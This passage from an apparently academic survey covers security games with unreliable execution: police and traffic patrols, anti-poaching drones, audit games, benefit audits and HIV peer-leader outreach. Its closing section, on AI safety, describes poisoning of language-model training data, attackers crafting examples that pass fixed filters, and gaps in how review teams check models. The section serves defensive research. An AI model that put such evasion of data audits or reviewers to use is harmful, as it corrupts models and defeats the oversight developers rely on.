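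A linear program chooses the patrols that minimize

Σ p(s, a) [1 − o(s, a)],

where o(s, a) is the probability that drivers on that road at that time obey the law, and p(s, a) is a weight based on past citations. Brown and colleagues call this sum the expected number of violations. However, they calculate p by dividing a road's yearly citations by its yearly traffic, so the program adds up violation rates instead. A lane with 10 cars a day and one citation per 100 cars gets ten times the weight of a highway with 10,000 cars a day and one citation per 1,000, although the highway produces 100 times as many citations. Multiplying each weight by the traffic volume would correct this.

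The program also adds up the coverage from different patrol cars, so it overestimates coverage when two units patrol together, as the fare inspection program does.

### Patrolling where there are no records

Police write citations only where they patrol, so a road they never visit has no citations on record. A program that relied on these records would keep sending patrols to the same places. Brown and colleagues counter this with a parameter β between 0 and 1. At each intersection, the unit must take each available road with at least β times the probability that road would have under a uniform random choice. With two roads to choose from and β = 0.2, each has a probability of at least 10%.

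Setting β to 0 exploits the data fully, and setting it to 1 makes the patrol completely random. The police can compare plans for several values and choose a compromise. But the rule guarantees little coverage on remote roads, because it applies separately at each intersection. If a unit can reach a road only by taking the less favoured of two options five times in a row, β = 0.2 guarantees only a 0.1⁵ probability of reaching it, or one in 100,000.

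Brown and colleagues tested the plans in simulations with real traffic and citation data. Violations rose with β, as expected. The optimized plan's advantage over random patrols depended heavily on the drivers' threshold. It was large if drivers always obeyed at 1% coverage, moderate at 10% and minimal if they always obeyed only at 100%. Brown and colleagues assumed these thresholds instead of measuring them, so the simulations can't show how much Singapore would gain. They also didn't compare the MDP with a plan that ignored delays.

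Planning in steps of six minutes instead of two cut computing time almost tenfold and left violations virtually unchanged. The Singapore Police Force was evaluating STREETS when the paper appeared, but the paper reports no field results.

### Drivers who react to what they have seen

In *When Security Games Hit Traffic*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2017) doubt that Stackelberg games suit traffic enforcement. They argue that drivers respond to weather, congestion and the police they have seen, without working out the patrol strategy. They also object that such games are designed to catch reckless drivers, while the police want to prevent accidents. The second objection is unfair to STREETS, which minimizes violations and doesn't reward catching drivers, although fewer violations don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

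Their own model minimizes expected serious accidents. For each road and time, it multiplies the risk of an accident without police by the share of that risk that patrols fail to remove. A neural network trained on 11 years of Israeli accident reports estimates the risk. The effect of patrols comes partly from a study of police cars in Dallas and partly from the judgement of the Israeli traffic police:

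- a patrol car reduces the risk on its own stretch of road by 36%;
- the effect lingers after the car leaves, at 18% one time step later and 9% after two;
- the risk on adjacent stretches falls by 5%;
- where effects overlap, the largest counts in full and the others count half.

A car that stays for a second time step reduces the risk in that step by 36% + 9% = 45%. The value of a move depends on where every car has already been, so a plan's payoff can't be calculated by adding a fixed value for each move. Rosenfeld and Kraus proved that, in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within any constant factor of the best unless P = NP.

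The ROSE algorithm finds the best plan and is often fast enough in practice. It first plans as if overlapping patrols lost none of their effect. It then adds a penalty for each overlap in that plan and solves the problem again, repeating until no new overlaps appear. If two patrols would prevent 0.4 and 0.2 accidents separately but only 0.5 together, the penalty is 0.1.

ROSE produces a single deterministic plan. Drivers in the model react only to past and current patrols, so randomizing among plans would give an average of their results, which can't beat the best plan. Real drivers, however, may learn a repetitive schedule.

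### Four months on Israeli roads

Rosenfeld, Maksimov and Kraus (2020) extended this work and tested ROSE with the Israeli traffic police. In simulations of the national road network with up to 30 cars, ROSE's plans reduced expected accidents by 5.5%, compared with about 1% for an experienced officer's plan that kept cars permanently on the most dangerous roads. The simulations used the same estimates of patrol effects as ROSE, so the field test was a stricter check.

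It ran from January to April 2019 in the Shfela district, which has about 100 road segments. The table compares serious accidents there in the same four months of each year with those in the neighbouring HaSharon district and elsewhere.

| | Change from 2017 to 2018 | Change from 2018 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Shfela | −8% | −15.5% |
| HaSharon | −8% | −9.5% |
| Rest of Israel | −7% | −11% |

Serious accidents fell more sharply in Shfela than in any other Israeli district, from 77 to 65. If Shfela had followed the rest of the country, it would have had about 69, so the apparent benefit is about four accidents. Chance alone typically changes a count of this size by about eight.

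Most of the improvement came in the first two months. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that drivers may have begun to anticipate the patrols, but they also mention operational constraints and random variation. They propose forcing some roads into or out of the plan at random, much as STREETS does with β. The police had asked them not to do this during the trial.

Average speeds were also 8% higher at the places and times officers patrolled in Shfela than at those patrolled in HaSharon. This suggests that ROSE sent the Shfela officers to more dangerous roads. It doesn't show that drivers slowed down, and overall average speeds didn't differ significantly between the two districts.

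The trial provides almost no evidence about execution uncertainty. The police received a 24-hour schedule each morning and adjusted it themselves when something went wrong. They asked for a new one only occasionally. They didn't share their adjustments with the researchers, so the researchers couldn't tell how closely the patrols followed the plan.

Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend recalculating the whole plan after a delay. With five or ten cars in Shfela, this took 36 seconds on average. Each new plan is still calculated as if nothing else will go wrong, so this method can't choose a slightly worse route for its lower risk of delay. The patrol MDP can, if the defender knows the delay probabilities.

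### Police work without an attacker

Police also control crowds, deal with accidents and help the public. Joe, Lau and Pan (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Solve Dynamic Bi-objective Police Patrol Dispatching and Rescheduling*, point out that much of this work involves no attacker, and that nobody could write a sensible payoff table for it. They treat it as a scheduling problem that aims both to keep police visible in every area and to reach incidents quickly.

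Unlike the patrol MDP, where interruptions happen to units, Joe and colleagues' model has a dispatcher who chooses which unit to interrupt and then repairs the schedules. Sending the nearest car may leave an important area empty or put the next incident out of reach. A neural network trained on simulated shifts estimates how useful each possible set of schedules is likely to be later, and a search procedure uses these estimates to choose the repairs. The new schedules must stay close to the original ones.

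The real incident data were classified, so Joe and colleagues used synthetic data for four police sectors. They compared each method with a rule based only on the immediate reward, measuring how many incidents police reached within the target time.

| Sector | Learned method | Nearest available car |
|---|---|---|
| A: 7 units, 14 areas | +18.4% | −11.7% |
| B: 4 units, 23 areas | +36.6% | +48.5% |
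| C: 3 units, 6 areas | −5.1% | −6.2% |
| D: 7 units, 23 areas | +33.9% | +10.1% |

The learned method did clearly better than sending the nearest car in sectors A and D, but not in B or C. It took less than ten seconds per decision on average, which is fast enough for a dispatcher.

The model rewards time spent on patrol without accounting for whether anyone changes their behaviour as a result. This makes sense for answering emergency calls, because medical emergencies happen regardless of the patrol schedule. It is less suitable for deterring crime, because a thief could exploit a schedule that scores highly.

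### Offenders who look for opportunities

Many thieves fall between a terrorist who studies patrols for weeks and a driver who reacts to a police car in front of him. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Opportunistic Security Game*, model thieves who travel around a metro system, know something about the patrols and steal when they see a chance. The police still commit to a randomized strategy first, but the model changes four assumptions about the attacker:

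- He doesn't choose a single attack in advance. He moves from station to station and may commit several crimes before leaving the system.
- He doesn't know the patrol strategy exactly. His belief is a weighted average of the true strategy and one in which officers choose every move at random. The weight on the random strategy, b, measures his bias.
- He reacts to what he sees. If an officer is at his station, he doesn't steal. If not, he rules out that station as her present location and updates his belief about where she may be.
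- He doesn't always choose the best target. Better targets are only more likely.

The last change replaces best response with a formula. The thief values station j at

E(j) = (1 − believed coverage on arrival) × attractiveness / travel time,

and goes there next with probability E(j)^λ / Σ E(h)^λ, where the sum runs over all stations. Attractiveness is the probability that he would steal there if no officer were present. As in Rahman and colleagues' model of attackers, λ measures how reliably he picks the best option.

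Suppose he is choosing between two stations. The first has an attractiveness of 0.8 and believed coverage of 0.25, and is two time steps away, so its value is 0.8 × 0.75 / 2 = 0.3. The second has an attractiveness of 0.5 and believed coverage of 0.2, and is one step away, so its value is 0.4. He chooses the second station 57% of the time with λ = 1 and 70% of the time with λ = 3, while a best responder would always choose it.

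In this model, the police choose the best strategy against a fixed description of the thief's behaviour. That behaviour need not be optimal for him, so the solution is no longer an equilibrium. The problem also can't be written as a linear program, because the police's payoff depends on where the thief and the officers are at the same time, and the thief's next move depends on what he has just seen. The standard solvers that Zhang and colleagues used for this nonlinear problem may stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

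An approximation called COPS speeds up the calculation by tracking the thief's station and whether an officer is there, but not the exact location of every officer. In a system with 12 stations and two officers, COPS usually converged on a plan within 800 seconds, while the exact method had made no progress after 3,200 seconds.

In simulations, the new plans led to less crime than a standard Stackelberg plan or random patrols for every value of λ and b tested. This remained true when the police used one fixed value for λ or b instead of the correct one. But the simulated thieves behaved as the new model assumes, while the Stackelberg plan was designed for a single carefully chosen attack. The comparison therefore shows how much more crime occurs when police plan for the wrong kind of offender, but not which kind uses the Los Angeles Metro.

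Zhang and colleagues state that the Metro also deployed COPS, but the two-day MOPSS test of crime patrols had no comparison group.

Officers in this model always complete their moves, and thieves avoid every officer they see, so the officers never make an arrest. A realistic version would have to include arrests that interrupt patrols.

### Drones that miss poachers

In South African parks, conservation teams fly drones with thermal cameras at night to look for poachers. A drone can alert nearby rangers and switch on its lights to scare a poacher away, but it can't stop him itself. Software helps find people in the video but sometimes misses them. *To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) examines how the defender should use drones that miss a poacher with probability γ.

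An officer who misses a train knows it and can ask for new orders. But when a drone fails to detect a poacher, it is still where the defender planned to put it, and she can't tell that anything has gone wrong. She therefore can't give a separate instruction for missed poachers, only one for whenever the drone reports nothing, whether or not someone is there.

The game proceeds as follows:

1. The defender commits to probabilities for placing rangers and drones and for using the lights, and then draws a plan.
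2. The poacher, who knows the probabilities, chooses a place.
3. If a drone is there, it detects him with probability 1 − γ and either switches on its lights or doesn't.
4. A nearby ranger goes to any detection. If there is none, she checks a neighbouring place chosen in advance.
5. The poacher sees the lights, or fails to see them, and decides whether to continue or flee.

Lights can deter a poacher even when no ranger is coming, as long as the defender doesn't bluff too often. Suppose the poacher gains 2 from a successful attack, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 if he flees. He has no reason to continue if his chance of capture when he sees the lights is at least two-thirds, because 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0. The defender can therefore bluff once for every two genuine warnings.

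If the defender believes her drones never miss anyone, she will never turn on their lights unless they detect someone, and never send a ranger to check a place that already has a drone. A poacher who knows this can go to a place with a drone and hope it misses him. If the lights stay off, he knows he is safe.

### How the best signals change

Bondi and colleagues illustrate the problem with four places, one ranger and two drones. The ranger starts at place 2 and can reach any of the others. The defender's payoff is −5 if an attack succeeds and 0 if she catches the poacher or he flees. With perfect drones, she can protect all four places by putting the drones at places 1 and 3 and having the ranger check place 4. If γ, the probability that a drone misses a poacher, is 0.5, a poacher who attacks place 1 under this plan succeeds half the time, and the defender's expected payoff is −2.5.

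A better plan for γ = 0.5 randomizes both the second drone and the ranger's check.

| | Probability of a drone | Probability that the ranger checks if there is no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 1 | 2/9 |
| Place 3 | 6/9 | 3/9 |
| Place 4 | 3/9 | 4/9 |

At place 3, the drone warns the poacher if it detects him or if a ranger is due to check there. It also warns him in 70% of the remaining cases, when it has not detected him and no ranger is coming. If he ignores a warning, his chance of capture is exactly two-thirds, so he has no reason to continue. He succeeds only when a drone is there, misses him and gives no warning, which happens one time in 12. The defender's expected payoff rises to −5/12, or about −0.42.

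That figure assumes the poacher breaks ties in the defender's favour. His expected payoff is 1/6 at each of places 1, 3 and 4. If he chose place 1 instead, he would succeed 7/18 of the time and the defender's payoff would be −1.94, which is still better than −2.5, but most of the improvement would be gone.

The poacher may also misread the signal, for example because trees hide the lights. This resembles observation uncertainty in RECON, except that he misjudges the signal on a given night instead of the long-run coverage. Bondi and colleagues proved that the defender's loss from ignoring such mistakes can be arbitrarily large, because a poacher who misses the warning may continue when the defender expects him to flee.

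### What ignoring the errors costs

Bondi and colleagues compared their algorithm, GUARDSS, with a plan that ignored missed detections. They used 20 random maps, each with ten places, one ranger and three drones. As γ rose from 0 to 0.9, the defender's scaled payoff fell by 12% with GUARDSS and by 210% with the other plan. When they varied the poacher's mistakes about signals instead, it fell by 1% with GUARDSS and by 18% with the other plan.

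Poachers exploited the faulty drones. Under the plan that ignored missed detections, the place they chose had a drone 68% of the time, compared with 19% under GUARDSS. The defender didn't need to know γ exactly. In initial tests, an error of 0.1 or 0.2 in her estimate usually changed her payoff by no more than 5% or 6%. This helps because a team can test its software on videos of people in known positions, but the software may perform differently in another park.

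Better planning can't make up for very poor drones. On maps with 15 places, adding two or three drones to a team of three rangers was better than adding a fourth ranger when γ was 0.3. Neither option was clearly better at 0.5, and the extra ranger was better at 0.8.

Bondi and colleagues also simulated a real park with ten likely poaching sites, one ranger and three drones that missed 30% of poachers. GUARDSS did best, and the plan that ignored missed detections did worse than using no drones. The drones and detection software were already in use in South Africa, but the signalling strategy had only been simulated. The strategy also assumed that rangers always reach a neighbouring place in time, so a park would still have to allow for delays.

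### Learning from incomplete ranger records

Rangers on foot miss things too, especially wire snares in dense vegetation. Their records, like Singapore's traffic citations, contain only what patrols found. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, try to correct for this when forecasting poaching in two Ugandan national parks.

They divide each park into squares of one square kilometre and estimate two probabilities separately. One is the probability r that poaching takes place in a square that month, and the other is the probability p that a patrol visit detects it if it does. If several visits find nothing, the likelihood of that record is

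(1 − r) + r × Π(1 − p),

where the product runs over the visits. For example, if r is 30% and each visit would detect poaching 40% of the time, two visits without a find lower the probability of poaching to 13%. A method that treated the empty record as proof of safety would put it at zero.

The forecast also uses the previous month's patrols, because rangers may deter poachers from one square and push them into a neighbouring one. A neural network passes information between neighbouring squares and refines a simple linear forecast. Starting from that forecast helps because conditions change quickly, and only about three years of records are useful for training.

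On past data, Kong and colleagues' method had an average score of 0.411 for Murchison Falls National Park and 0.205 for Queen Elizabeth National Park, where 1 would be a perfect forecast. The best alternatives averaged 0.384 and 0.186. The new method didn't always score higher, and in 2019 it scored 0.409 at Murchison Falls while another neural network scored 0.526. Earlier forecasting methods had been tested in the field for one month and five months, but Kong and colleagues had not yet tested theirs with rangers.

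Poachers may respond to new patrols, so rangers need more than a forecast to decide where to patrol. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) therefore combines a generative model of poachers' behaviour with a game used to choose robust patrols. Its tests used synthetic and real poaching data. However, Kong and colleagues note that the method doesn't account for imperfect detection, so its patrols could neglect places where rangers have searched but missed the snares.

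## Adapting the model to audits, public health and AI evaluation

Plans for audits, outreach and AI evaluation can go wrong, as patrols can, when an auditor runs out of time, an invited volunteer stays away, or a reviewer overlooks a fault. Researchers have carried over different parts of the patrol model to each field. Audit games keep the leader and follower but assume every planned audit takes place. Work on outreach allows for people who don't turn up but has no human attacker. A recent proposal for AI evaluation keeps the leader and follower but leaves unreliable reviewers as an open problem.

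### Audits in which the defender sets the punishment

Hospital staff need access to patient records, and some open records they have no reason to see. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) treats the hospital as the defender, an employee as the attacker and each access to a record as a target. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each target, and the employee then chooses a violation. It's reasonable to assume the employee knows the probabilities, because a hospital can publish its audit policy. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit scheme, like a cipher, should work even when everyone knows how it operates.

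The defender also chooses a punishment x between 0 and 1. If she audits the attacked target with probability p, the expected payoffs are

- attacker: p(C − x) + (1 − p)U
- defender: pc + (1 − p)u − ax

Here C and U are the attacker's payoffs with and without an audit, before any punishment, and c and u are the defender's. The term ax is the hospital's loss from a harsh regime, such as lower productivity among frightened staff, which it incurs whether or not it catches anyone.

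Suppose an employee gains 0.6 from reading a celebrity's record and 0.2 from reading a neighbour's if he isn't audited. He gets 0 if he reads neither, and loses x, the punishment, if the hospital audits the violation. To deter a violation worth U, the hospital must audit it with probability at least U/(U + x). With x = 0.2, that means 75% for the celebrity's record and 50% for the neighbour's. A hospital that can make only one audit can't do this, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%. The smallest punishment that deters both violations is about 0.35, with audit probabilities of 63% and 37%. If a is large, the hospital may prefer a milder punishment and accept some violations.

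Choosing p and x together is difficult because the attacker's payoff depends on their product. For any fixed x, the problem is a linear program. But the defender's best payoff may rise and fall more than once as x increases, so she can't find the best x by repeatedly halving the range. Blocki and colleagues use the fact that, apart from some simple special cases, she audits each unattacked target either not at all or just enough to make it as attractive as the attacked one. This leaves a problem with a single unknown, which their algorithm solves to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

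Real organizations have several auditors, each with limited authority, such as a manager who may check only her own staff. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) handle this by limiting the total coverage of groups of targets. If only two managers may audit a certain five targets, the coverages of those five can add up to at most 2. Any coverages that respect all such limits correspond to assignments the managers can carry out. With 200 targets and 100 auditors, this method reduced computing time from 234 minutes to 81.

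The later paper also lets the defender set a separate punishment for each violation. Her optimal punishment for the violation she expects is then always zero, because punishing it would lower her payoff and push the attacker towards violations that are worse for her. A hospital would find it hard to justify publicly why it doesn't punish the violation it expects.

### Looking for clues before auditing

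Auditors often begin with a cheap preliminary check, such as interviewing key employees. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) adds this stage to the game. The defender commits to a plan for both stages, and the attacker chooses a target. The defender then investigates some targets and uses the clues she finds to decide which to audit. Clues are more likely at the attacked target than at others, but an investigation may miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

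Clues let the defender maintain the same threat of an audit while carrying out fewer audits. Suppose she has to audit a target half the time when it is under attack. Without clues, she must audit it half the time whether or not it is attacked. If an investigation produces a clue 80% of the time when the target is under attack and 10% of the time when it isn't, she can investigate with probability 62.5% and audit only if she finds a clue. An attacker still faces an audit half the time (0.625 × 0.8), but if he stays away, she audits the target only about 6% of the time (0.625 × 0.1).

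Liu and Shen proved that the auditor loses nothing by always auditing a target where she finds a clue. She also doesn't need to investigate the target she expects the attacker to choose, because the savings come from the targets he leaves alone. These results apply to plans in which the decision to audit a target depends only on the clue from that target. Some simplification is necessary because 50 targets have 2⁵⁰ combinations of clues. However, a plan that also used clues from other targets might do better.

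In simulations with 50 targets and an audit budget of 5, adding an investigation budget of 0.1 clearly raised the defender's payoff when investigations were cheap and accurate. Because this gave her extra resources, Liu and Shen also calculated the budget she would need to match that payoff without investigations. At every level of accuracy they tested, investigations saved more than they cost.

The model allows for wrong clues but assumes that every planned audit takes place. It also requires the audit budget to hold only on average. Suppose a department has five auditors, each able to do one audit a day, and each of 50 targets independently requires an audit on 10% of days. The average would be five audits a day, but more than five would be due on 38% of days. With a fixed staff, the department would have to postpone some of them, and the attacker's risk would be lower than planned.

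### Many applicants and the worst equilibrium

Benefit agencies face thousands of followers at once. The US Supplemental Security Income program, for instance, pays only applicants who report less than $2,000 in countable assets, and it can't verify every claim. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that commits to an audit rate for each kind of claim, after which applicants decide whether to report truthfully.

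In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for a false claim to the higher payment is 4, and each audit costs the agency 1. If the agency audits higher claims with probability p, a false claim brings an average of 2 − 4p, while an honest claim to the lower payment brings 1. Honesty therefore pays better when p is above 25%.

The agency values an honest lower claim at 3, an honest higher claim at 4 and a false claim at 0, before payments, penalties and audit costs. At audit rate p, its average payoff per applicant is 2 − p/2 if everyone is honest, and p if everyone claims the higher payment. At exactly 25%, applicants are indifferent between the two, so the agency gets 1.875 if they are honest and 0.25 if they all claim the higher payment. Das and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the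 agency, the opposite of the tie-breaking rule in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. No audit rate is then optimal, because the agency should audit above 25% but can always do better by moving closer to it.

Applicants also affect one another when the agency has a fixed number of audits. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the agency can audit 200 claims for the higher payment. If everyone is honest, there are 500 such claims, and each faces a 40% chance of an audit. Lying doesn't pay, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if everyone claims the higher payment, the chance falls to 20%, and lying is also an equilibrium. The agency needs more than 250 audits to rule out this second equilibrium.

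When there are more than two levels of payment, applicants entitled to a threshold amount or more report honestly, and those below it make whichever false claim pays best. The agency can therefore find a nearly optimal policy by comparing a limited number of policies. In some three-level examples, the agency does better to tolerate some false claims than to pay for enough audits to stop them. If the mix of applicants is unknown and keeps changing, the agency can learn over repeated rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero.

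### Allowing for unfinished audits

Das and colleagues leave noisy or partial verification for future work, but the problem is easy to solve if the agency completes a known share of its planned audits. It can then calculate the audit rate to plan by dividing the rate it needs by that share. In the two-payment example, this gives the following results.

| Share of planned audits completed | Planned rate that deters false claims |
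|---|---|
| 100% | More than 25% |
| 80% | More than 31.25% |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 25% or less | None |

An agency that planned to audit 26% of higher claims but completed only 80% of those audits would audit 20.8% of the claims. Every applicant entitled to the lower payment would then lie, and the agency's payoff would be 0.21 instead of the expected 1.87. If it planned to audit 32%, it would complete audits of 25.6% and its payoff would be 1.87, assuming that an unfinished audit costs nothing. With a fixed number of audits and 1,000 applicants, it would have to schedule 313 audits instead of 251.

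The agency may know only that it will complete between 70% and 90% of its scheduled audits. It can then plan for the worst case, as in RECON, and schedule audits for 36% of higher claims. If it completes 90% after all, it audits 32.4% of higher claims and gets a payoff of 1.84, about 0.04 less than with perfect foresight. In exchange, it is protected against a loss of more than 1.6.

Raising the penalty can also make up for missed audits. With a penalty of 5 instead of 4, a planned audit rate just above 25% is enough even if the agency completes only 80% of its audits. In the hospital example, the smallest punishment that deters both violations rises from about 0.35 to 0.54 at the same completion rate.

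These calculations assume that applicants can't predict which audits the agency will miss. If claims arrive evenly, an agency that finishes every audit from January to November and none in December completes about 92% of them, but anyone who applies in December can lie safely. Complicated claims may also take longer to check, so the people who make them may face a lower risk of being caught. The agency needs a completion rate for each kind of claim and each period because an overall average can hide these gaps.

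### Outreach when invited people stay away

Drop-in centres for homeless young people train a few of them as peer leaders, who encourage their friends to use condoms and get tested for HIV. Deciding whom to train is an influence maximization problem, which means choosing a small group to spread a message as widely as possible through a social network. In the standard model, each person who hears the message passes it to each friend with probability p. In practice, according to *Algorithmic Social Intervention* (2018), the centre doesn't fully know who is friends with whom or how readily information spreads, and invited youth may not come.

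Yadav (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities*, studied the last problem. In a small field trial, 14 of 18 invitations failed. Many homeless youth have no fixed phone number, and some decline to take part. Staff could invite many more people than they need, but they consider it unethical to turn away anyone who accepts, and each person gets too little attention in an overcrowded session.

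Yadav shows that the natural alternative, listing twice as many good candidates as there are places and inviting them one at a time until the session is full, can backfire. Suppose there is one place, p is one half and the message travels only one step. Candidate B has six friends, three shared with A and three with C. A and C each have five friends.

| Peer leaders trained | Friends reached on average |
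|---|---|
| A alone | 2.5 |
| B alone | 3 |
| C alone | 2.5 |
| A and B | 4.75 |
| A and C | 5 |

The best pair is A and C, so a centre that listed two candidates would leave out B, the best single choice. It would train whichever of A and C accepted first and reach 2.5 friends instead of 3. It should invite B first and turn to A or C only if B is unavailable.

Yadav's algorithm, CAIMS, plans such sequences over several days. Each day, staff can check whether a few specific people are at the shelter, invite some of them, or stop until the next day. The planner has only probabilities for who is present, so Yadav uses a partially observable MDP, in which the current state is uncertain. In the fare inspection model, by contrast, a delayed officer knows where she is. In simulations, CAIMS reached about 60% more people than the best earlier algorithms.

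This approach has contingency instructions like those in the patrol MDP, but nobody is trying to defeat the plan. A youth who stays away isn't reacting to the probability of an invitation. The centre therefore doesn't need to be unpredictable, and a definite plan that covers each contingency is enough.

### Nature in place of the attacker

Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth experiencing homelessness*, bring back an opponent, but not a human one. Their system, CHANGE, treats the unknown probability p as if nature chose it to make the plan look as bad as possible. The planner chooses a probability distribution D over possible groups of peer leaders so as to maximize

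min over p of E[f(S, p) / OPT(p)],

where S is a group drawn from D, f(S, p) is the expected number of people it reaches and OPT(p) is the number the best possible group would reach. Without the division by OPT(p), nature would always choose the smallest p, at which few people hear the message whoever the peer leaders are.

In this invented example, the centre chooses between two groups.

| | People reached if p is low | People reached if p is high | Lowest share of the best possible |
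|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Group 2 | 16 | 80 | 80% |

Choosing group 1 with probability 2/7 and group 2 with probability 5/7 guarantees about 86% on average, whatever p is. But the centre runs the program only once with these young people, so if it draws group 1 and p is high, it gets only 50%.

Wilder and colleagues randomize mainly for computational reasons. Randomizing makes a defender harder for an attacker to predict, but it has no such benefit here because p doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Finding a single group with a good worst case is NP-hard even to approximate, while finding a good distribution over groups is manageable. In practice, they draw several groups from it and use the best.

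CHANGE plans for the worst case only for p. For attendance, it plans for the average case, assuming that each invited person independently comes with probability 0.5. If staff invite eight people to a session for four, there is a 14% chance that six or more will come and an equal chance that two or fewer will. The program therefore holds several sessions. After each one, CHANGE chooses whom to invite next, taking into account who has already been trained.

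The figure of 0.5 came from pilot studies. Yadav's trial, in which only 4 of 18 invitations succeeded, suggests that attendance can be much lower, although his count includes people whom staff couldn't reach. If attendance were 22%, eight invitations would bring fewer than two people on average. Later sessions could make up some of the shortfall, but the plan for each session would still use the wrong rate.

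Wilder and colleagues also considered how their own method might fail in practice. They had developed a more sophisticated way to map friendships, with better theoretical guarantees, but each interview determined whom to interview next, so one person who couldn't be found would have held up the whole process. CHANGE instead interviews some people at random and then a random friend of each, which tends to reach people with many friends.

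### Field results from Los Angeles and a larger trial

Before the larger trial, researchers ran three pilot studies with 173 homeless youth in Los Angeles, each testing a different way of choosing peer leaders to talk to others about HIV. Two used algorithms, HEALER and DOSIM, and in the third the centre chose the most popular youth. *Activating the "Breakfast Club"* (2017) reports that after three months, about 74% of those who weren't leaders had heard about HIV from one with HEALER and 72% with DOSIM, compared with about 35% when the centre chose. Each method was tested on only one group, so differences between the groups could account for some of the gap, although Yadav's simulations suggest that the shape of their friendship networks doesn't explain it.

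The pilots did not test planning for absences, however. HEALER and DOSIM both assume that everyone selected will take part, and staff dealt with absences as they arose.

Wilder and colleagues' trial enrolled 713 youth at three drop-in centres in a large American city over two years. Each centre tried three approaches at different times: peer leaders chosen by CHANGE, peer leaders chosen for their popularity, and no program. About 15% of participants in the first two groups became peer leaders. The table compares the odds of two kinds of risky behaviour in each of these groups with the odds in the group without a program, adjusted for earlier behaviour and other differences. An odds ratio below 1 means less risky behaviour, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

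| Peer leaders chosen by | Anal sex without a condom | Vaginal sex without a condom |
|---|---|---|
| CHANGE | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.04) |
| Popularity | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) | 0.88 (0.62 to 1.23) |

Only the first result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence is weak for Wilder and colleagues' conclusion that CHANGE was substantially more effective than choosing popular youth. The confidence intervals for the two methods overlap almost completely, and a significant result for only one method doesn't show that the two differ. CHANGE does have a practical advantage, because it needed friendship interviews with only about 20% of participants, while the popularity method used a survey of the whole network.

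The trial assigned whole groups to each approach because the message spreads between friends, which made randomizing individuals impossible. Participants reported their own behaviour, and 42% missed the three-month survey, although those who missed surveys had not reported significantly different behaviour at the start. The trial also tested CHANGE as a whole, so it can't show how much of any benefit came from planning for absences.

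### Three uses in AI safety

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose security games for three stages in the life of a large language model. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments. They focus on the people and institutions around the model, whose incentives they think existing safety methods neglect.

| Stage | Defender | Target | Attacker |
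|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Auditors who can recheck only some of the data | A piece of training data or human feedback | A contributor who submits corrupted data |
| Evaluation before release | An organization that assigns human and AI reviewers | A field of use, such as coding, medicine or law | Someone who exploits lightly reviewed fields, or uncertainty about where failures occur |
| Deployment | A provider that assigns models to tasks | A task or field of use | Someone who submits malicious inputs, or worst-case failures |

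### Checking training data

Developers often train models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, many of them collected through crowdsourcing platforms. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of such data noticeably changed a model's answers. Attacks on the text used in earlier training needed only about 250 corrupted examples, even for larger models. Existing filters use fixed criteria, so an attacker can design examples that pass them, whereas a randomized audit policy would be harder to evade.

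The value of an audit depends heavily on whether reviewers recognize bad examples. Suppose an attacker submits 250 bad examples and the developer checks 1% of all data at random. The chance of finding at least one is 92% if reviewers recognize every bad example, but 22% if they recognize one in ten. Even when the audit finds one, almost all the corrupted data stays in the training set unless the discovery leads the developer to the rest. The audit would therefore work mainly as a deterrent, which requires contributors to have something to lose.

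Kim and colleagues accept that contributors can't see the whole audit policy but may learn which kinds of data reviewers tend to recheck. They call it conservative to assume that attackers observe the policy, because a policy that withstands some leakage should also work in milder conditions. That is true in zero-sum games but not in general. In the two-target game, for example, the even split gives the defender a payoff of 5 if the attacker observes it and 0 if he doesn't.

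Estimating the payoffs may be the hardest part, because the developer would need to know how much a particular corrupted example harms the finished model. Kim and colleagues suggest influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given piece of training data. They warn that noise, collusion between contributors and changes in the data over time would complicate the estimates.

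### Assigning unreliable reviewers

In the evaluation game, the defender decides how much reviewing effort to give each field of use. Reviewers then test the model with existing methods such as red-teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour. Coding errors may be frequent but fairly harmless, while medical errors may be rarer and far more serious. Kim and colleagues want the payoffs to reflect the risk of rare disasters rather than average error. They call this a central challenge and expect it to become harder as models and attackers change.

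They also list unreliable reviewers as an open problem. Human experts, weaker AI models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework describes all of them as resources in a security game. To see why this matters, suppose an undetected fault causes a loss of 9 in medicine and 3 in coding, and one review team divides its time between them. If the team finds every fault in the field it reviews, it should spend 75% of its time on medicine, which makes the expected loss 2.25 in either field.

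Now suppose the team finds only 60% of medical faults and 90% of coding faults. Under the same plan, an attacker would choose medicine, and the expected loss would be 9 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.6) = 4.95. The team should instead spend all its time on medicine, which reduces the loss to 3.6. It should review medicine more because it is worse at finding faults there, and an attacker will exploit that weakness.

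Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults independently, 16% of faults get past both. If they are similar AI models with the same blind spots, they may miss the same 40%, and the second adds nothing. The defender therefore can't simply add up the reviewers' contributions, just as it can't for two patrol units at one station. When both reviewers miss a fault, nobody knows they missed it, as when a drone misses a poacher.

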